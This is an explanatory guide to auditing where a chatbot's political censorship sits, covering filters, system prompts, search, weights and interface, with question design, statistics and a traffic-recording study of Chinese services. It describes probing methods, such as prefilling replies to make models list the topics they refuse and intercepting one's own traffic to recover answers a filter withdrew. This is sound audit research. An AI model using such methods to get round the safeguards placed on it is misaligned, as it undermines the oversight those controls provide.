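# How to find out where a chatbot's censorship is implemented

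## Where a restriction can sit between the question and the answer

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Almost all chatbots decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Some also restrict political subjects, which Chinese law requires. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe rules of August 2023 under which AI-generated content must reflect "socialist core values" and must not threaten national unity or the government's authority. They also list reports of state pressure on chatbots in Vietnam, Russia and Iran, and point out that a private owner can impose a political line without any law.

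A user who asks about a restricted subject sees only the result, which may be an apology, an error notice, or a smooth paragraph that leaves out the main event. The result rarely shows which part of the service caused it, because a chatbot service is a chain of separate programs and a restriction can act at any of six places, or layers: the input filter, the system prompt, the search step, the model's weights, the output filter and the interface. To show what each layer does, this section follows the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" along the chain. Chinese censors have suppressed accounts of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing for decades, and most of the evidence about chatbot censorship comes from Chinese services, which researchers have studied more than any others and whose models are often available for anyone to download.

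### From the keyboard to the screen

The web page or phone app sends the question to the provider's servers. There an input filter, software outside the model, may check it before the model runs. The simplest filters compare the question with a list of forbidden words. More elaborate ones use a classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories such as "allowed" and "not allowed". If the filter finds a match, the service sends back a notice and the model generates nothing. The user therefore sees no search and no half-finished answer, only the same notice each time. Some services also send a code that identifies the cause. The error list of Alibaba Cloud, which sells access to the Qwen models, has an entry for input or output that an inspection system has blocked as suspected sensitive content. Services outside China use such filters too. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service runs both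 the question and the answer through a set of classifiers, although these target harmful content in general.

When a question passes the filter, the service adds it to a longer text that begins with the system prompt, instructions that the operator writes and the user normally never sees. A single line in it about avoiding Chinese politics could be enough to produce a refusal. The model would generate that refusal itself, in wording that might vary between attempts, and it would look much like a refusal that came from training. But a refusal caused by the system prompt disappears when the prompt is missing. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page for the Claude chatbot, explains that the company's apps start every conversation with such a prompt and that updates to it do not apply to the API, the interface through which other programs use the model. Anthropic publishes only the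 version used in some chats with web search turned off, so a published prompt may not be the one behind a given answer.

Many services can then search the web and add what they find to the text. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, a paper for a 2026 security conference) describes two possible blocks at this step. The first comes before any search results reach the user's device. The second comes after the results have arrived but before the first word of the answer, which leaves a set of sources with no answer. Search can also slant an answer without blocking anything. If the search engine returns only state media on the events of 1989, the model will summarise state media, and the answer may change when the auditor switches the search off.

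Only now does the model run. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, turn the assembled text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The service picks a token, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. For an answer made of tokens x₁ to xₙ after an assembled text c, the probability of the whole is

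p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Training can restrict a subject only by changing these probabilities. A model refusal, meaning a refusal that the model itself generates as its answer, is a continuation that has become likely. Suppose an apologetic opening has a probability of 0.6. About six in ten fresh attempts will then begin with an apology, and the other four may describe the shootings. A keyword list applied to the same question gives the same outcome every time. The model can also answer without refusing but give a false account, such as a fluent description of Beijing in 1989 that leaves out the deaths. That kind of restriction leaves no code and no notice, and an auditor can recognise it only by comparing the answer with an independent account.

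Services usually show an answer a few words at a time, and an output filter may check the text during that process or after it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the system that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, uses around its own service. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to another DeepSeek model, along with eleven written standards, and that model's verdict determines whether the service withdraws the exchange. The standards don't mention any political event, but one requires answers to comply with local policies, laws and regulations, and an answer about Tiananmen would most plausibly fall under it. Because keywords in the question trigger the review, the removal of an answer may depend on how the user phrased the question, even when it looks like a reaction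 to the answer itself.

When such a filter removes an answer, text that the user has already seen disappears, and a refusal message with the same wording every time usually replaces it. In the data accompanying a filtered answer, Microsoft gives "content_filter" as the reason the text ended.

The last place a restriction can sit is the interface, where code in the web page or app can hide text that has already reached the device. Ablove and colleagues recorded network traffic from live Chinese services and found blocks at the input, search and output stages.

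### Two sources inside the weights

The weights count as one layer because they act together, in a single calculation. A restriction can nevertheless enter them at two different times.

The earlier stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. What the model can say about 1989 depends on what that collection contains, and developers routinely filter it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines some of the usual tools, including a list of sexual vocabulary from the filters for C4 and T5 (a text collection and a model from Google) and an automatic classifier for toxic text. A list of political terms would work in the same way, and Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* reporting that Chinese companies begin by removing "problematic" material and compiling keywords. Pretraining can also restrict a model without the developer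 intending it. If state censorship has removed a subject from the public web in one language, a model trained on that web learns only from what remains. Ball and Hackemann say this is why Western models can also avoid sensitive subjects when the question is in Simplified Chinese.

Ball and Hackemann treat filtering the pretraining data as the most fundamental kind of control, since a model cannot produce information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the assembled text supplies it. Ablove and colleagues doubt that developers can filter so thoroughly. They think there is too much text for anyone to exclude everything objectionable, and add that a model can invent objectionable content it never read. For an event as widely documented as the Tiananmen killings, the pretraining data seem much more likely to contain a thin or slanted record than none at all. A small protest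 in a provincial town, with a few posts that censors deleted within hours, could be missing altogether.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first give the model example questions with good answers to imitate. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and software adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred ones more likely. The model can learn to refuse questions about 1989 if the examples include such refusals, or to give the official account if the raters prefer it. According to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, China's internet regulator requires providers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must decline, along with 20,000 to 70,000 more for testing whether its answers are "safe".

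If pretraining left a gap, the model lacks the facts and cannot give them however the question is phrased, although it may invent some, whereas if post-training taught a refusal, the facts may still be in the weights. Facts that a model demonstrably holds but does not give when asked are withheld knowledge, and finding them is strong evidence against a simple gap in the pretraining text.

A refusal taught in post-training is part of the model, so switching off the provider's filters will not remove it, though further training may well do so. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, objects to the common picture of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as a detachable filter on a neutral core. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and the pretraining text was never neutral. Ball and Hackemann call the changes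 made in post-training shallower than those made in pretraining, because further training can remove them. This is compatible with Lin's view.

### What an auditor can reach

Four kinds of access matter in practice. The app is the provider's website or phone program. The API reaches the same provider's models without the app. Downloaded weights are available for models that the developer has released as "open weights", and an auditor can run these models on their own machine, which is called a local run. During a local run, the auditor can also record activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes a text.

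| Access | Layers it can expose | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| App | All six, mixed together; the traffic to the device helps to separate the filters and the interface | Whether a model refusal comes from the system prompt or the weights |
| API | The weights, plus any filters that the provider applies to API requests | The app's own system prompt, search step and interface |
| Downloaded weights | The weights alone, under instructions that the auditor chooses | Everything that the provider adds on its servers |
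| Activations | The inside of the weights, including signs of facts that the answer omits | Every layer outside the model |

A model's API may include the provider's filters, so a test through the API doesn't necessarily test the model alone. For example, Alibaba Cloud's guide to its filtering service shows an API request to a Qwen model ending in an error message that gives the output as the reason for the block. Running the model locally is the only way to be certain that the provider's filters are removed.

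Writers on auditing usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they disagree about what "grey-box" means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to the model's internals, including activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a deployment's logs, the system prompts in force and the documents the service retrieves from, but not the model's internals. Anyone with those records could answer many questions about censorship directly, but outsiders seldom get them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that third-party access to the most advanced systems is often limited to an API and still depends on the developer's discretion.

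### Why the location matters

A filter runs on the host's servers, so another company that downloads R1 and offers it to its own customers does not get DeepSeek's keyword list or reviewing model. A Tiananmen answer that DeepSeek's app would withdraw can then stay on the screen. The new host may build its own filter, as DeepSeek recommends to anyone who offers R1 as a service. Trained behaviour comes with the download and carries over into whatever the new host builds, whether or not the host is aware of it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points to political censorship in R1 that also carries over to models distilled from it, meaning models that learned by imitating its answers. In security research, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), on removing hidden triggers from models, similarly observes that a change to the weights travels with them, while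 a filter has to be enforced on every route by which people use the model.

Where a restriction sits also determines how long a finding about it stays valid. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and change a filter without retraining the model, so an audit of an app describes the app only as it was during the test. A downloaded file of weights does not change, so anyone can repeat the test on it years later. A different result would then come from a difference in how the test was run, not from a change in the model.

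Who is responsible for a restriction also depends on where it sits. Whoever runs the service chooses its filters, and whoever trained the model chose which refusals to teach it. A gap in the pretraining text may not be the choice of anyone at the company.

### When layers overlap

Nothing obliges a provider to choose one layer. For a simple case in which each layer either blocks a question or lets it through, write bᵢ = 1 if layer i blocks it and bᵢ = 0 if it does not. The user gets an answer only if

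(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) … (1 − b₆) = 1,

which requires every b to be zero. If the input filter and the weights both block the Tiananmen question, removing the filter changes nothing that the user can see beyond, perhaps, the wording of the refusal. An auditor who tested only the filter might wrongly conclude that it does not restrict the subject. If removing one layer does bring the answer back, and nothing else has changed, that layer was the only one blocking the question.

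A layer can hide the effects of layers before or after it. An input filter hides everything after it because the model never runs. A model refusal hides the output filter because the refusal contains nothing for the filter to catch. Search can hide a gap in the weights by supplying facts the model never learned. Coding each layer as zero or one also misses some interactions between layers. The model's wording varies between attempts, so the output filter may retract one answer to a question and allow the next in full, even if the policy has not changed.

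Censorship therefore often sits in more than one layer, and the layer can differ between two questions put to the same chatbot. Lin describes R1's censorship as partly in the weights and partly in the filters around the official service. Comparing the app with the downloaded model can reveal this division. For models whose weights nobody outside the company can download, he thinks no outside test can find the boundary between the two.

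## Choosing the questions and counting the answers

Comparing an app with a downloaded model works only if the auditor asks both the same questions and sorts their answers by the same rules. The auditor also needs to ask each question several times, because a single refusal could come from a keyword list that blocks the question every time or from a model that refuses it half the time.

### Where the questions come from

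Most audits start from subjects that specialists already know to be sensitive in China. The German AI company Aleph Alpha did this for a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, published on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the test, the company picked its questions by hand, on subjects such as the Tiananmen killings, Xinjiang, Taiwan, the political opposition and internet censorship. A specialist can check every question on such a list and write down beforehand what a full answer would contain, but the list will leave out any subject the specialist didn't think of.

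Records of deleted social-media posts show what censors have removed, which may not be what specialists expect. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2013 study by King, Pan and Roberts, which found that Chinese censors often left even harsh criticism of the government online and mainly removed posts that could lead to collective action. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites other studies in which a negative tone best predicted removal, so a cheerful post on a sensitive subject might survive. An auditor who uses these records will ask about local protests and everyday complaints as well as famous events.

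Liu and colleagues also found that chatbots refused requests for help mobilising people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. A list of questions only about historical events would miss this.

Current news can go on the list too. *Controlling information in the age of AI* includes a test from July 2025, at the height of a scandal over the lead poisoning of hundreds of children. DeepSeek replied that the government had already taken steps to investigate. But answers about recent events are harder to interpret, because the model depends on the search step for anything that happened after its training text ends. A vague answer may only mean that it lacked information.

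Auditors use a language model to expand a short list of questions into more than people can write. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects. This produces many questions but no new subjects, and an auditor learns much less from 80 questions about Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, than from one question on each of 80 subjects. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* starts instead from a full copy of Wikipedia, which brings in subjects with no obvious connection to China.

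### Finding subjects nobody listed

Rager and colleagues built a program that gets the subjects from the model itself. It resembles a web crawler, which finds new pages by following links from pages it already has. The program starts from one generic phrase for a sensitive topic and writes the opening words of the model's reply, or of the reasoning that some models produce before they reply, so that the model continues with a list of topics it avoids. The program keeps at most the first ten items of each list and drops any whose meaning is close to an item it already has.

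A list that a model produces about itself may not match how it behaves. Rager and Bau (2025) warned in *Auditing AI Bias*, an earlier post about DeepSeek's R1, that they did not yet fully understand how such lists relate to the model's behaviour. The crawler therefore tests each new item separately. The model writes six requests about the item and then tries to answer them. If it fails to write or answer at least half, the item counts as refused and becomes a starting point for further lists. At the end, another language model groups the refused items into topics.

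If attempts are independent and each test makes only six requests, a topic that the model refuses 60% of the time will reach the threshold in about 82% of tests. One that it refuses 30% of the time will still reach it in about 26%. One crawl will therefore miss some restricted topics and list others that the model usually answers.

To check the method against a known answer, Rager and colleagues ran it on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers published its safety training data. Those data cover 36 topics. The paper's abstract reports that the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the 83% reported in the results. Asking the model what it refuses turned up 28 topics and took fewer prompts.

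The crawler did much better on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama model that DeepSeek trained further. Direct questions brought up none of the subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but the crawler found refusals on Taiwan, human rights, protests, Covid-19 and censorship, among others. The original Llama answered questions on all of these.

It also found refusals in a model that its developer, Perplexity, had declared free of them. Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove political censorship and had checked the result with a fixed set of questions. Rager and colleagues found Party-related refusals in a compressed copy, which stores each weight with less precision to reduce computing costs, but none in the full-precision copy. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API was running the compressed copy, and Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.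 The fixed question set may not have been the reason Perplexity missed the refusals, since the company had tested a different version from the one its customers were getting.

The method works only if the tester can write the start of the model's reply, which most commercial APIs did not allow in 2025. It detects refusals but not slanted answers, and it cannot show whether a refusal was trained deliberately or is an unintended side effect of training.

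### What a percentage from each set would mean

Published sets differ so much in size and selection that their percentages are rarely comparable.

| Set | Size | How questions got in | What a percentage describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha, as Jarvis AI reports it | 967 questions | Chosen by hand as sensitive in China | Behaviour on subjects that specialists know |
| *Controlling information in the age of AI* | Over 100 questions on about 30 topics | Chosen as sensitive, including current news | The same, for a much smaller list |
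| *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* | 10 questions in two languages | Written by hand, all on Taiwan | Behaviour on one subject |
| Casademunt and colleagues | 90 questions | Kept because one model answered them badly | Behaviour on questions already known to go wrong |
| Rager and colleagues | No fixed set | Kept because the model refused them | No rate, only a list of topics |

Casademunt and colleagues wanted questions to test ways of getting honest answers. From 960 generated questions, they kept the 100 that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, used ten for tuning and tested on the other 90. This selection suits their purpose, but it can't be used to estimate how often Qwen censors, because it leaves out the questions Qwen answered more accurately.

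Keeping the questions that drew the most false answers inflates the measured rate of false answers, even when no question is more sensitive than another. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 960 questions falsely, and an auditor collects five answers to each. By luck alone, about 56 questions will have three or more false answers and another 197 will have two. If the auditor keeps the worst 100, about 52% of the answers already collected for them will be false. New answers to the same 100 questions would bring the figure back to about 20%. In a real set, some questions are harder than others, and the auditor will tend to keep the harder ones. New answers then remove only the inflation due to luck, so the rate will still be higher than for the full set.

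The choice of questions can also bias a rate downward. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that sometimes drew a true answer over ones the model always refused, so their set understates flat refusal. An auditor who wants a rate has to decide which questions it covers and fix the set before seeing any answers.

### Controls, languages and fresh sessions

A refusal rate means little unless the auditor knows how the chatbot normally behaves. Lingua Sinica, an online publication on Chinese-language media, reported that the Chinese model GLM-4.7 failed on political questions but gave detailed answers about typhoon preparations and sights in Shanghai. These answers show that the model was working, but the two sets of questions differ in more than their political sensitivity. For example, a cautious model might avoid any question about deaths. A matched control question keeps the form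 and changes the subject. "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" could be paired with "What happened in San Francisco in October 1989?", which is about a deadly earthquake.

Liu and colleagues used a stricter version of this idea with ten models, setting otherwise identical requests in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the request set in China. General caution cannot explain this difference, because the requested activity was the same. It could explain why Chinese models refuse sensitive requests more often overall, as Pan and Xu had found, so Liu and colleagues do not consider that finding sufficient evidence.

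A political question set abroad isn't always a neutral control, though. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), describes how DeepSeek V3.2 brings Beijing's official positions into answers about human rights in Estonia or press freedom in the United States. Compared with such answers, a slanted answer about Xinjiang looks less unusual than it is. Auditors therefore also need a control question with no political content.

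The language of the questions also affects the answers. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study by the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of open questions in five languages. Most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, than in English, Russian or Spanish. The gap was much larger in Chinese models, but American models had one too. A gap between languages is therefore not enough to show a filter or deliberate training, and comparison with models from outside China helps to show how much of it is ordinary.

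*Bilingual Bias* points in the opposite direction. DeepSeek Chat passed five of its ten questions in Chinese and only one in English, and the paper suggests that Chinese developers deliberately aim propaganda at English-speaking readers. Ten questions are too few to support that. Only questions with different verdicts in the two languages are evidence of a difference, and in the best case for the paper there are four, all passed in Chinese and failed in English. If language made no difference, all four would still favour the same language with probability 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. The paper also used Traditional characters, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Ozerov found answers in Traditional slightly less favourable to Beijing than answers in Simplified.

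Parallel questions must have the same meaning. For *Bilingual Bias*, two bilingual researchers checked this by translating the questions back. A careless translation can also add or drop a word on a filter's list, and the resulting change in the answers would look like a difference in the model. The answer format should also stay the same. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned much more about which answer was expected.

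Each question also needs a new conversation. A chatbot normally adds the earlier exchange to the text that the model continues, so an early refusal can make later ones more likely. Ten refusals in one conversation may therefore be one refusal that led to the other nine. In an app, the auditor should also turn off any memory of past conversations and mix sensitive and control questions so that a change in the service during the test affects both.

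### Sorting the answers

Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse and more often endorse official positions, so counting refusals alone misses much of the censorship. A coding scheme has to separate several outcomes. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* quotes Qwen answers that illustrate three of them.

| Code | What the coder looks for | Example |
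|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer, whatever the reason | On Tiananmen, Qwen reminded the user that questions should comply with the law (CBS News) |
| Deflection | A move to another subject | Asked about Winnie the Pooh, whom dissidents compare to Xi Jinping, Qwen suggested other questions about China's development (CBS News) |
| Omission | True statements without the main fact | An account of Beijing in 1989 with no deaths |
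| Official line | The government's position as settled fact | Z.ai, the chatbot of GLM's developer, recited that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times" (Lingua Sinica) |
| Falsehood | A claim that the evidence contradicts | Qwen denied that there are forced labour camps for Uyghurs (CBS News) |
| Balanced answer | The main facts and the main positions in dispute | An account that gives both the killings and the government's justification |

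One answer can fit several codes, so the coder should record each code separately. Accuracy needs its own entry because an official statement can be true. Coders should also keep the full text of each answer and any error code. *Bilingual Bias* groups evasive replies and API error codes together as "soft censorship". That is fine for measuring whether users get an answer, but an auditor trying to locate the cause needs to distinguish filter blocks from model refusals.

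Omission is the hardest code to apply because nothing in the text is wrong. Casademunt and colleagues therefore made a list of facts for each question. They collected 20 answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini, which answers these questions accurately, and split the answers into single facts. They kept the facts that appeared at least three times and that another model confirmed, which left over 1,500 facts for 90 questions. A judge then marks each fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted in the answer being tested. No ordinary answer contains every fact on the list, so the researchers also scored GPT-4.1-mini to see how many facts to expect.

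When an audit combines the codes into one score, how it treats refusals can decide the result. Ozerov's scale runs from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable), and readers can choose to count refusals as 0, count them as +1 or leave them out. A model that gives 60 refusals, 10 favourable answers, 10 mixed ones and 20 critical ones scores −0.10 if refusals count as 0, +0.50 if they count as +1 and −0.25 if they are left out.

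Aleph Alpha's benchmark classifies each answer as balanced, official position, evasion or refusal. Six Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in 17 to 41% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Two Western models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Small, gave balanced answers in 70% and 92% of cases respectively. Claude's result suggests that a model can fall well short of 100% for reasons unrelated to Chinese censorship, so it is better to compare Chinese models with Western ones than with a perfect score.

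Jarvis AI points out that Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies and gains commercially from such contrasts, but that it also published its method and example answers, which others can check. With 967 questions, chance would move a figure of 41% by only about three points either way, so the choice of questions and the scoring matter more.

### Checking the judge

Classifying thousands of answers by hand takes a long time, so auditors often use another language model to do it. Casademunt and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. An AI judge can rate a slanted answer as balanced because its tone is calm, or overlook an omission because it lacks the omitted fact too. Giving it a list of facts to look for should help with the second problem.

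Judging errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Aleph Alpha reported that Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia, followed the Party line in 17% of its answers. It blamed about 3,500 training examples, out of 9.3 million, that DeepSeek and Qwen models had generated. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the slanted answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the true share of slanted answers is p, the judge will report

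0.8p + 0.1(1 − p).

A reported 17% then means a true share of 10%. A judge that never raised a false alarm but missed one slanted answer in five would also report 17% if the true share were about 21%. Without the judge's error rates, readers can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Measuring those error rates requires at least two people to code a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model wrote each answer. Raw agreement can make the judge look better than it is. Suppose the human coders find ten slanted answers out of 100 and the judge also finds ten, but only four are the same. The two agree on 88 answers, even though the judge missed six of the ten slanted ones. If both had picked ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that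 was possible. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Scores assigned by people need checking too. *Bilingual Bias* was written by a member of Taiwan's parliament, who also scored the answers. A second reviewer looked at ambiguous cases, but the paper concedes that a formal test of agreement between independent coders would have been stronger. An answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government to pass, so one that merely described the dispute could fail.

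### How many attempts are enough

A model chooses its words partly by chance, so asking a question once shows only one of the answers it might give. Casademunt and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and found that Qwen3's answers about the Uyghurs were usually false but occasionally true.

If a model refuses a question with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it refuses all n attempts with probability pⁿ. With five attempts, the number Ablove and colleagues used in their traffic study, a question with p = 0.6 has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of looking completely blocked, even though the model answers it 40% of the time.

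A question that the model answered five times out of five could still have a refusal rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level. If the refusal rate is p, the chance of seeing no refusal in five answers is (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5% until p reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. Ten answers without a refusal lower the limit to 26%, and it takes 29 to bring it under 10%.

Asking several questions gives much stronger evidence than asking one. Suppose an auditor sends 20 questions five times each and gets 100 refusals. A model that refused each question 90% of the time would refuse all 100 times with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. A filter that applies a fixed rule to the question would give the same result every time, so the 100 refusals favour such a rule over the 90% model by more than 30,000 to one.

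Partial refusals also help show where the censorship is implemented. If a model refuses each of 20 questions 60% of the time and each question is asked five times, about 18 of them will get a mixture of answers and refusals. With a keyword list, a question tends to be refused either all five times or never.

A model that refuses 99% of the time would produce 100 refusals in a row with probability 0.37, so very firm training can look like a rule. The calculation also fails if the auditor picked the 20 questions because the service had refused them, and then counted those same refusals.

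Repeating a question can also mislead if the attempts are not independent. A service may store an answer to save computing costs and send it again when the same question arrives, so five attempts yield only one sample. Sampling at temperature zero has a similar effect. Temperature controls how much chance goes into choosing each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. If an apology has a 0.6 probability of opening the answer and the only alternative has 0.4, the apology will open nearly every answer at temperature zero, making a weak tendency look like a ban.

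Matched control questions can reveal both problems. If five attempts at the San Francisco question also return identical text, the repetition comes from caching or the temperature setting and is not evidence of a censor's rule. The auditor can then spread the attempts over several days, add a different harmless phrase to each request while keeping the sensitive words, and raise the temperature if the API allows it. If the control answers now vary and the sensitive question still fails every time, caching and zero temperature no longer explain the refusals.

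## Recording the traffic between the chatbot and the user's device

Once the questions are fixed, an auditor can start with the app, the only form of access that includes every layer. A refusal on DeepSeek's page can look the same whether the service rejected the question at once, stopped after a search or withdrew an almost complete answer. What the server sent to the browser usually differs between these cases, and the auditor can record the data without the provider's help.

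### Why an answer can disappear

A model writes one token at a time, so a long answer can take half a minute. To let the user start reading sooner, the server streams the answer, sending each piece as soon as it is ready over a connection that stays open until the answer ends. All five Chinese services that Ablove and colleagues studied used the same web standard for streaming, in which the server replies to one request with a long series of short messages. Kimi, Moonshot AI's chatbot, sent the beginning of an answer about the Opium Wars as "The", then " Op", then "ium". Code in the web page adds each piece to the text already on the screen.

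A service that streams its answers through an output filter must either delay the text or risk showing part of a forbidden passage. Suppose the model writes g tokens per second, and the filter reads the answer in batches of b tokens and takes c seconds to check each one. If the service holds every batch until the filter has approved it, the first words appear b/g + c seconds late. If it sends the text immediately and checks it afterwards, up to b + gc tokens of a forbidden passage reach the user's device before the check finishes. At 50 tokens per second, with batches of 100 tokens and half a second per check, the service can either add 2.5 seconds to the wait or expose up to 125 tokens, about 90 English words.

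A service that sends text before filtering it can only withdraw the text later, which takes two layers. The output filter on the server flags the text and signals the interface, which replaces the text with a fixed refusal message. The auditor's recording still contains the deleted text because it had already left the server.

Neither the model nor an input filter could retract text on its own. A model can only add tokens to the end of its answer, so if it described the shootings of 1989 for three paragraphs and then apologised, the three paragraphs would still be there. An input filter acts before there is any text to remove.

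### Reading an encrypted connection

Chat services encrypt their traffic, but the auditor's browser decrypts each answer to display it. The auditor can copy the readable data from the browser, or run a program between the browser and the internet and set the browser to trust it. That program decrypts each message, saves a copy and passes the message on. Security researchers call this a man-in-the-middle position. Using it on other people's connections is an attack, but the auditor records only their own. Websites are easier to record than phone apps, because many apps won't connect through such a program.

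The recording contains far more than the conversation, since a chat page also loads images, reports errors and sends usage statistics. Ablove and colleagues searched the recording for the text of the question to find the relevant part. On Qwen's site, this led them to a request that opened a new chat. A second request brought back the answer in pieces, and a third marked it as complete. They joined the pieces to get the full text as the server had sent it.

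They also needed to know what the user would have seen. A second program operated the browser like a person, clicking on the text box and typing the question one character at a time with short pauses, then saved the answer from the page. Comparing the saved answer with the recorded traffic reveals when an answer has been retracted. When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China is, the traffic contained a complete two-sentence answer that named Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

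Recording only the answer stream can miss some signals. Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, sends its pop-up notices through a separate connection that stays open for the whole session. These notices include the conversation's number but not the question, so the researchers had to match each notice to its question.

### The design of the March 2025 study

Ablove and colleagues tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen between 9 and 16 March 2025. DeepSeek was running its V3 model and Qwen its 2.5-Max model, and all five services had web search available. Three specialists in Chinese information controls helped write 80 questions that might be sensitive. The researchers put each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, then sent all 240 versions to every service five times, for a total of 6,000 attempts.

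Each question went into a new chat. If a service replied that the user had sent too many requests, the program tried again later, so the count of blocks should not include ordinary usage limits. The researchers ran the full list on each service at most once a day, so the five attempts at a question fell on different days and the service was unlikely to be repeating a stored answer.

The study doesn't cover chatbots that only people in China can use. Many Chinese chatbots accept only mainland phone numbers, which are linked to identity cards, so the researchers had to choose services they could reach from outside. All 80 questions were also potentially sensitive, and without neutral control questions the study can't show how often the same signals appear in answers about, say, cooking. This hardly matters where the server sends an error that names the content filter, but it does matter where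 the researchers had to infer a block from the way a page behaved.

### What a block looks like at each stage

At the conference where they presented the study, Ablove and colleagues went message by message through an exchange in which Qwen was asked for information about mass surveillance in China. The server accepted the request, searched the web, and sent the browser a list of sources that included Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and *MIT Technology Review*. It then sent the answer a few words at a time. The answer described a network of monitoring systems run by the central government, then the surveillance and detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. It had reached the cameras in Chinese cities when an error named "data_inspection_failed" arrived, and the page replaced the text with a content warning.

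Qwen's error also has a field for the stage, which reads "output" in such a case. If the filter had reacted to the question, the field would have read "input" and the server would have rejected the request without sending any sources or text.

The other services use different signals, and only some include an explicit error.

| Stage of the block | What has reached the device | How the services signal it |
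|---|---|---|
| Input | No search data and no answer | DeepSeek and Kimi send a content-filter error; Qwen rejects the request with an error marked "input"; Doubao and Baidu-Chat suggest another subject in a pop-up |
| Before the search results | The search terms, but no results | Baidu-Chat ends the stream |
| After the search results | The list of sources, but no answer | DeepSeek and Kimi send a content-filter error; Baidu-Chat sends a refusal in one piece |
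| Output | Part or all of the answer | DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen break off with an error; Doubao breaks off with a fixed refusal message; Baidu-Chat sends the whole answer but its page displays only part of it |

DeepSeek sends the same kind of error at three stages, so the auditor has to identify the stage from the error's position in the stream. If the error arrives first, the service blocked the question at the input stage. If it comes straight after a list of sources, the service blocked the question after the search. If it interrupts a text, the output filter blocked the answer. An ordinary DeepSeek answer ends with the reason "stop", so the auditor can recognize an interrupted answer even if it breaks off at the end of a sentence.

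Errors like these are the best evidence outside observers can get, because they are the provider's own record of what its software did. The signals from Doubao and Baidu-Chat need more interpretation. For example, Doubao's input blocks consist of a fixed apology and a pop-up, but in some cases the words "Completed thinking" appeared before the apology. The page may add this label to every reply, or the label may mean that the model had run. Ablove and colleagues counted these cases as input blocks because the service's stored summary of the conversation contained only the apology.

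Some of the blocks after the search raise a similar doubt. A few of Kimi's blocks came with empty messages that normally appear at the start and end of a successful answer. The researchers did not count these as part of an answer because they contain no text, but they could mean that Kimi had begun to generate one. Baidu-Chat's single-piece refusal is just as ambiguous, because a service that wrote an answer, checked it on the server and then discarded it would produce the same traffic.

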